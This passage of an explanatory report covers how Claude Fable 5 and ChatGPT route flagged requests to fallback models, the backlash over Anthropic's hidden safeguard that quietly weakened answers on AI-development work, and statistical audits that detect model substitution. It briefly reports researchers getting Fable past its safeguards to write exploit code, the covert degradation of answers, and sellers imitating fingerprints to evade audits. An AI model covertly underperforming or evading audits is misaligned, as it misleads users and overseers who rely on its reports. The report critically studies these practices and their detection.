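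This complicates the earlier definition of a violation, in which the reference model refuses a harmful request and another model fulfils it. Anthropic's design assumes that a request can be too dangerous for Fable to answer but acceptable for Opus, so the harm depends on the model as well as the request. This assumption has to be tested subject by subject. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Handing that request to Opus 4.8 would therefore not have made anyone safer, though Anthropic considers it a borderline case that was unlikely to do harm.

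At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and the news article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* show that the share was far higher for some kinds of work.

| Where | Share that triggered a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions at launch | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests | about 8% |
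| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line programming | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI | nearly 100% |

On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so programmers doing this kind of work got performance closer to Opus than to Mythos. Falling back to Opus was still much more useful than refusing. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

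Many of the flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent, much as a compiler validator rejects any translation it cannot show to be faithful. The margin has since both widened and narrowed. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable for everyone. When the model returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

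In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost every biology question. Staff rewrote the rules that define what it should flag, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. That figure measures how often the classifier triggers, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the new version lets through. Anthropic reports only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. The 5% figure for all sessions predates both changes.

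### What users see now

The table compares the rules at launch with the rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Flagged request | At launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Some work on building leading AI models | A weakened answer from Fable, without notice | Opus 5 |
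| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8, if flagged as distillation | Blocked, with no fallback |

Anthropic now uses two fallback models because the safer choice varies by subject. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 in all areas, and its cybersecurity classifiers route risky requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers Opus 5 weak enough in biology to answer risky questions on that subject itself. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the newer Opus 5.5 has classifiers similar to Fable's and falls back to Opus 5 on biology.

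Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model switches and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a web page that Claude opens can trigger a fallback even if the user typed nothing risky. After a fallback, the app stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false alarm can lower the quality of many later answers.

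Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on themselves. Otherwise they receive a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when fallback is on, the response names the model that answered, a marker shows which model declined and why, and a log lists every attempt. If a classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the second model continues from the text already written, and the marker shows where its text begins.

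For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model declined these messages, so the answers carry no fallback marker. A program that looks only for the marker will miss the substitution, although each answer still names the model that wrote it.

Professional testers had a similar problem in June. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each model switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Anthropic had disclosed the switches, but where a busy reader could easily miss them.

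### The dispute over an unannounced safeguard

According to the original 319-page system card for Fable 5, the model would respond less effectively to requests to help develop leading language models, such as designing the infrastructure for training them. It would still answer, and the user would not know the answer was worse. The passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding a "steering vector" that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

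Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic later explained that it had hidden the safeguard so that it could keep it narrow. With a visible safeguard, users can see whether each request has triggered it and reword the request until it gets through. To withstand such probing, a visible safeguard has to cover more ground, so it takes longer to build and catches more innocent people.

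Critics objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is misaligned by definition. He accepted Anthropic's right to restrict its product and found the visible safeguards consistent, but thought the hidden one was more about protecting the company's lead. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported other reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and warned that it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the work it was hindering others from doing, so the frontier would keep advancing while power became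 more concentrated.

Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic to Anthropic, argued that minimizing the number of affected requests was the wrong goal. He considered a hidden safeguard that alters 0.03% of requests worse than an open switch to Opus on 0.3% if the people behind 3% of requests worry that theirs were altered. This seems to be the strongest argument against the policy, because users could not check whether the safeguard had affected them. Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage, and the 0.03% figure was Anthropic's own estimate.

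Anthropic backed down within two days, apologizing and telling reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the new rule, under which flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic warned that this would mean more false alarms. Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction, and Lambert wrote that the change addressed a main concern but did not fully restore trust.

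The episode shows that a rule that only requires a service to name its model can miss a substitution. The weakened model was a substitute for users' purposes, but it had the same name as the model it replaced, so a label reading "Claude Fable 5" would have been true under the original policy.

### ChatGPT's routers

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a router that chose between fast models and slower reasoning models. Many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users complained about inconsistent performance and a lack of control, and grieved the removal of older models that some had treated as therapists, friends or partners. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for some paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

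In September, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for safety. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said these models were designed to handle such contexts "with extra care". Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, who had chosen one model and received answers from another, sometimes in the middle of a personal conversation.

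This system sends risky messages in the opposite direction from Fable's. A model that reasons better is safer for a conversation about suicide, because the danger there is a careless reply. When someone asks for help building a weapon, the danger is an expert reply, so a model that knows less is safer. An operator who uses one "safe" fallback for every kind of risk will choose the wrong model for one of these cases.

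The disclosure was also weaker than Fable's. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. But ChatGPT chose a model separately for each message, so a user would have had to ask after every reply to know which model had written it.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and Go plans to reasoning models, according to release notes quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. OpenAI said they preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports two other reasons. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router was also expensive.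 OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had said that it raised the share using reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

According to The Decoder, the change also removed a safeguard, because the router had been sending messages that showed signs of distress to models designed to handle them. This closely resembles the deleted wipe of an encryption key. OpenAI changed the router for speed, cost and preference, and a protection that depended on it disappeared too. OpenAI considered the loss and answered that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. That answer may be sufficient, but a better average score does not show that the new model does as well on the messages the router used to send elsewhere.

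Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. In February 2026, The Decoder reported that Instant still answered requests that the router classified as not needing reasoning, or that came from users who had used up their allowance for heavier models. By mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI let users turn automatic switching between Instant and Thinking, the reasoning model, on or off. Paying users, now including those on Go, could also choose a model manually. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models and may have changed these arrangements again.

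### Testing which model an API serves

In all these cases, the company eventually disclosed what it was doing, but resellers that offer many developers' models through one connection may not. A reseller could charge for an expensive model, run a cheap one and keep the difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements showing undisclosed downgrades and billing irregularities in such services. It calls replacing the model for all traffic *substitution* and replacing it for a fraction of traffic *dilution*.

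*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model, *P*, and from the API, *Q*, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, one version measures the similarity of two answers by the positions at which their characters match. It then calculates

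difference = *S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 · *S*(*P*, *Q*)

where *S* is the average similarity between one answer drawn from each of the two sources. If the sources are identical, the difference is zero apart from sampling error.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit." The real model returns "apple" 90% of the time and "mango" 10%, while a cheap substitute returns them 60% and 40% of the time. The similarity of a word to itself is 1, and the similarity of "apple" to "mango" is 0 because they share no letter in the same position. The average similarity is 0.82 between two answers from the real model, 0.52 between two from the substitute, and 0.58 between one from each. The difference is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the seller uses the substitute for only a tenth of requests, the API returns "apple" 87% of the time and the difference falls to 0.0018. Replacing a tenth as many answers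 makes the difference a hundred times smaller, which is why dilution is much harder to detect.

A 2025 method, the *rank-based uniformity test*, takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from the trusted model for each prompt. It uses the trusted model's token probabilities to rank the API's answer among the trusted model's answers. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. To get the probabilities, the auditor normally needs to run the trusted model locally, which requires its weights.

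Three audits use other kinds of fingerprint. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge. *AgentProv* (2026) records which tool the model picks for a task from a given set, because ordinary text is becoming a less reliable fingerprint for models that work as agents. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that the named model would be unlikely to produce at any *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

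| Audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *KBF* | All 155 substitutions that made economic sense; 95% in simulations with 15% of requests replaced | None in 16 comparisons of a model with itself |
| *AgentProv* | All 630 pairs of different model versions | Not comparable |
| *API-TAIL* | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests replaced | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services |

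The perfect scores are limited evidence because they come from few comparisons. Finding no false alarms in 16 comparisons is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 17%, by the exact binomial bound used earlier for violation rates.

False alarms matter because honest providers run the same model with different settings and software, which also change the distribution of answers. *API-TAIL* found that tests made to tolerate these differences could have no power to detect 10% dilution with 200 requests. Its figures are the most realistic of the three, since they come from 143,955 responses by real services. But if 50 of 1,000 providers replaced a tenth of their traffic, the audit, with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate, would flag about 35 of those 50 and about 66 honest providers. Retesting would clear the honest providers flagged by chance, but not those whose unusual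 software had caused the alarm.

Sellers can also adapt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes earlier work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that output-only audits are often not robust to realistic substitution, and that many stronger methods need access that customers lack.

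These tests would probably not have uncovered Fable's hidden safeguard. If it affected 0.03% of traffic, 200 random ordinary requests had about a 6% chance of triggering it. An auditor who suspected the policy could have sent requests about training language models, but would have needed an unmodified copy for comparison, and only Anthropic and its partners had Mythos 5. *KBF* has the same limitation because it uses the developer's official API as its reference. It can catch a reseller, but if the developer weakens the official version, the reference weakens too.

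A positive result also shows only that the answers differ, not whether the replacement refuses fewer harmful requests or invents more facts. A customer who cares about those properties still has to test for them.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Microsoft's router and Anthropic's API both name the model, which is a good start. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes a feature of its Inspect testing software that records which model produced each answer, so evaluators no longer have to work this out from separate logs. The cases above suggest that a complete record needs four items.

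| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model behind each part of the answer | Two models may have written one reply |
| The reason for choosing it | A safety concern, a lower price and a used-up allowance call for different responses |
| Any change to the request or the model | A weakened model can keep its name |
| The checks that the answer or the model passed | A name alone does not tell the customer what anyone has tested |

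A developer who sees the fallback marker in Anthropic's API knows why it appeared, because only a safety classifier can trigger the fallback and an overloaded server produces an ordinary error. In early 2026, an Instant answer in ChatGPT could mean either that the router had classified the question as easy or that the user had used up their allowance. Someone who had asked a hard question would want to know which, because the second problem goes away when the allowance renews. A router that weighs quality against cost, such as Cloudflare's, should likewise indicate when price determined the choice of model.

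These services mostly lack the record of checks. It should separate checks on the answer from earlier tests of the model. For the travel company's service, it might show that Haiku answered because the router predicted no useful gain from Opus, and that a guard model found nothing harmful in the reply. It might then list the earlier test, in which Haiku produced no violations in 3,000 requests of the kind that Opus refuses, which suggests a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. The record should also include the test date and the versions of both models.

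Anthropic's worry about probing applies here too, because if the record included the classifier's exact score, attackers could see whether each rewording brought them closer to success. The service can withhold the score and threshold and still name the model, the category and the checks. This does tell attackers that they have been caught, and it involves the same tradeoff Anthropic accepted in June, a broader classifier with more false alarms.

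The record must also reach the person who relies on the answer. Anthropic gives it to the developer who calls the API, so the travel company could discard it before showing the reply to a customer. When an agent does the work, the software has to collect the records for all the intermediate answers and report any substitution with the final result.

Even a complete record is only the seller's statement and lacks the checkable proof that credible compilation provides. A dishonest reseller can set the model name in an API response to anything, and statistical audits are still the main way for an ordinary customer to check it.
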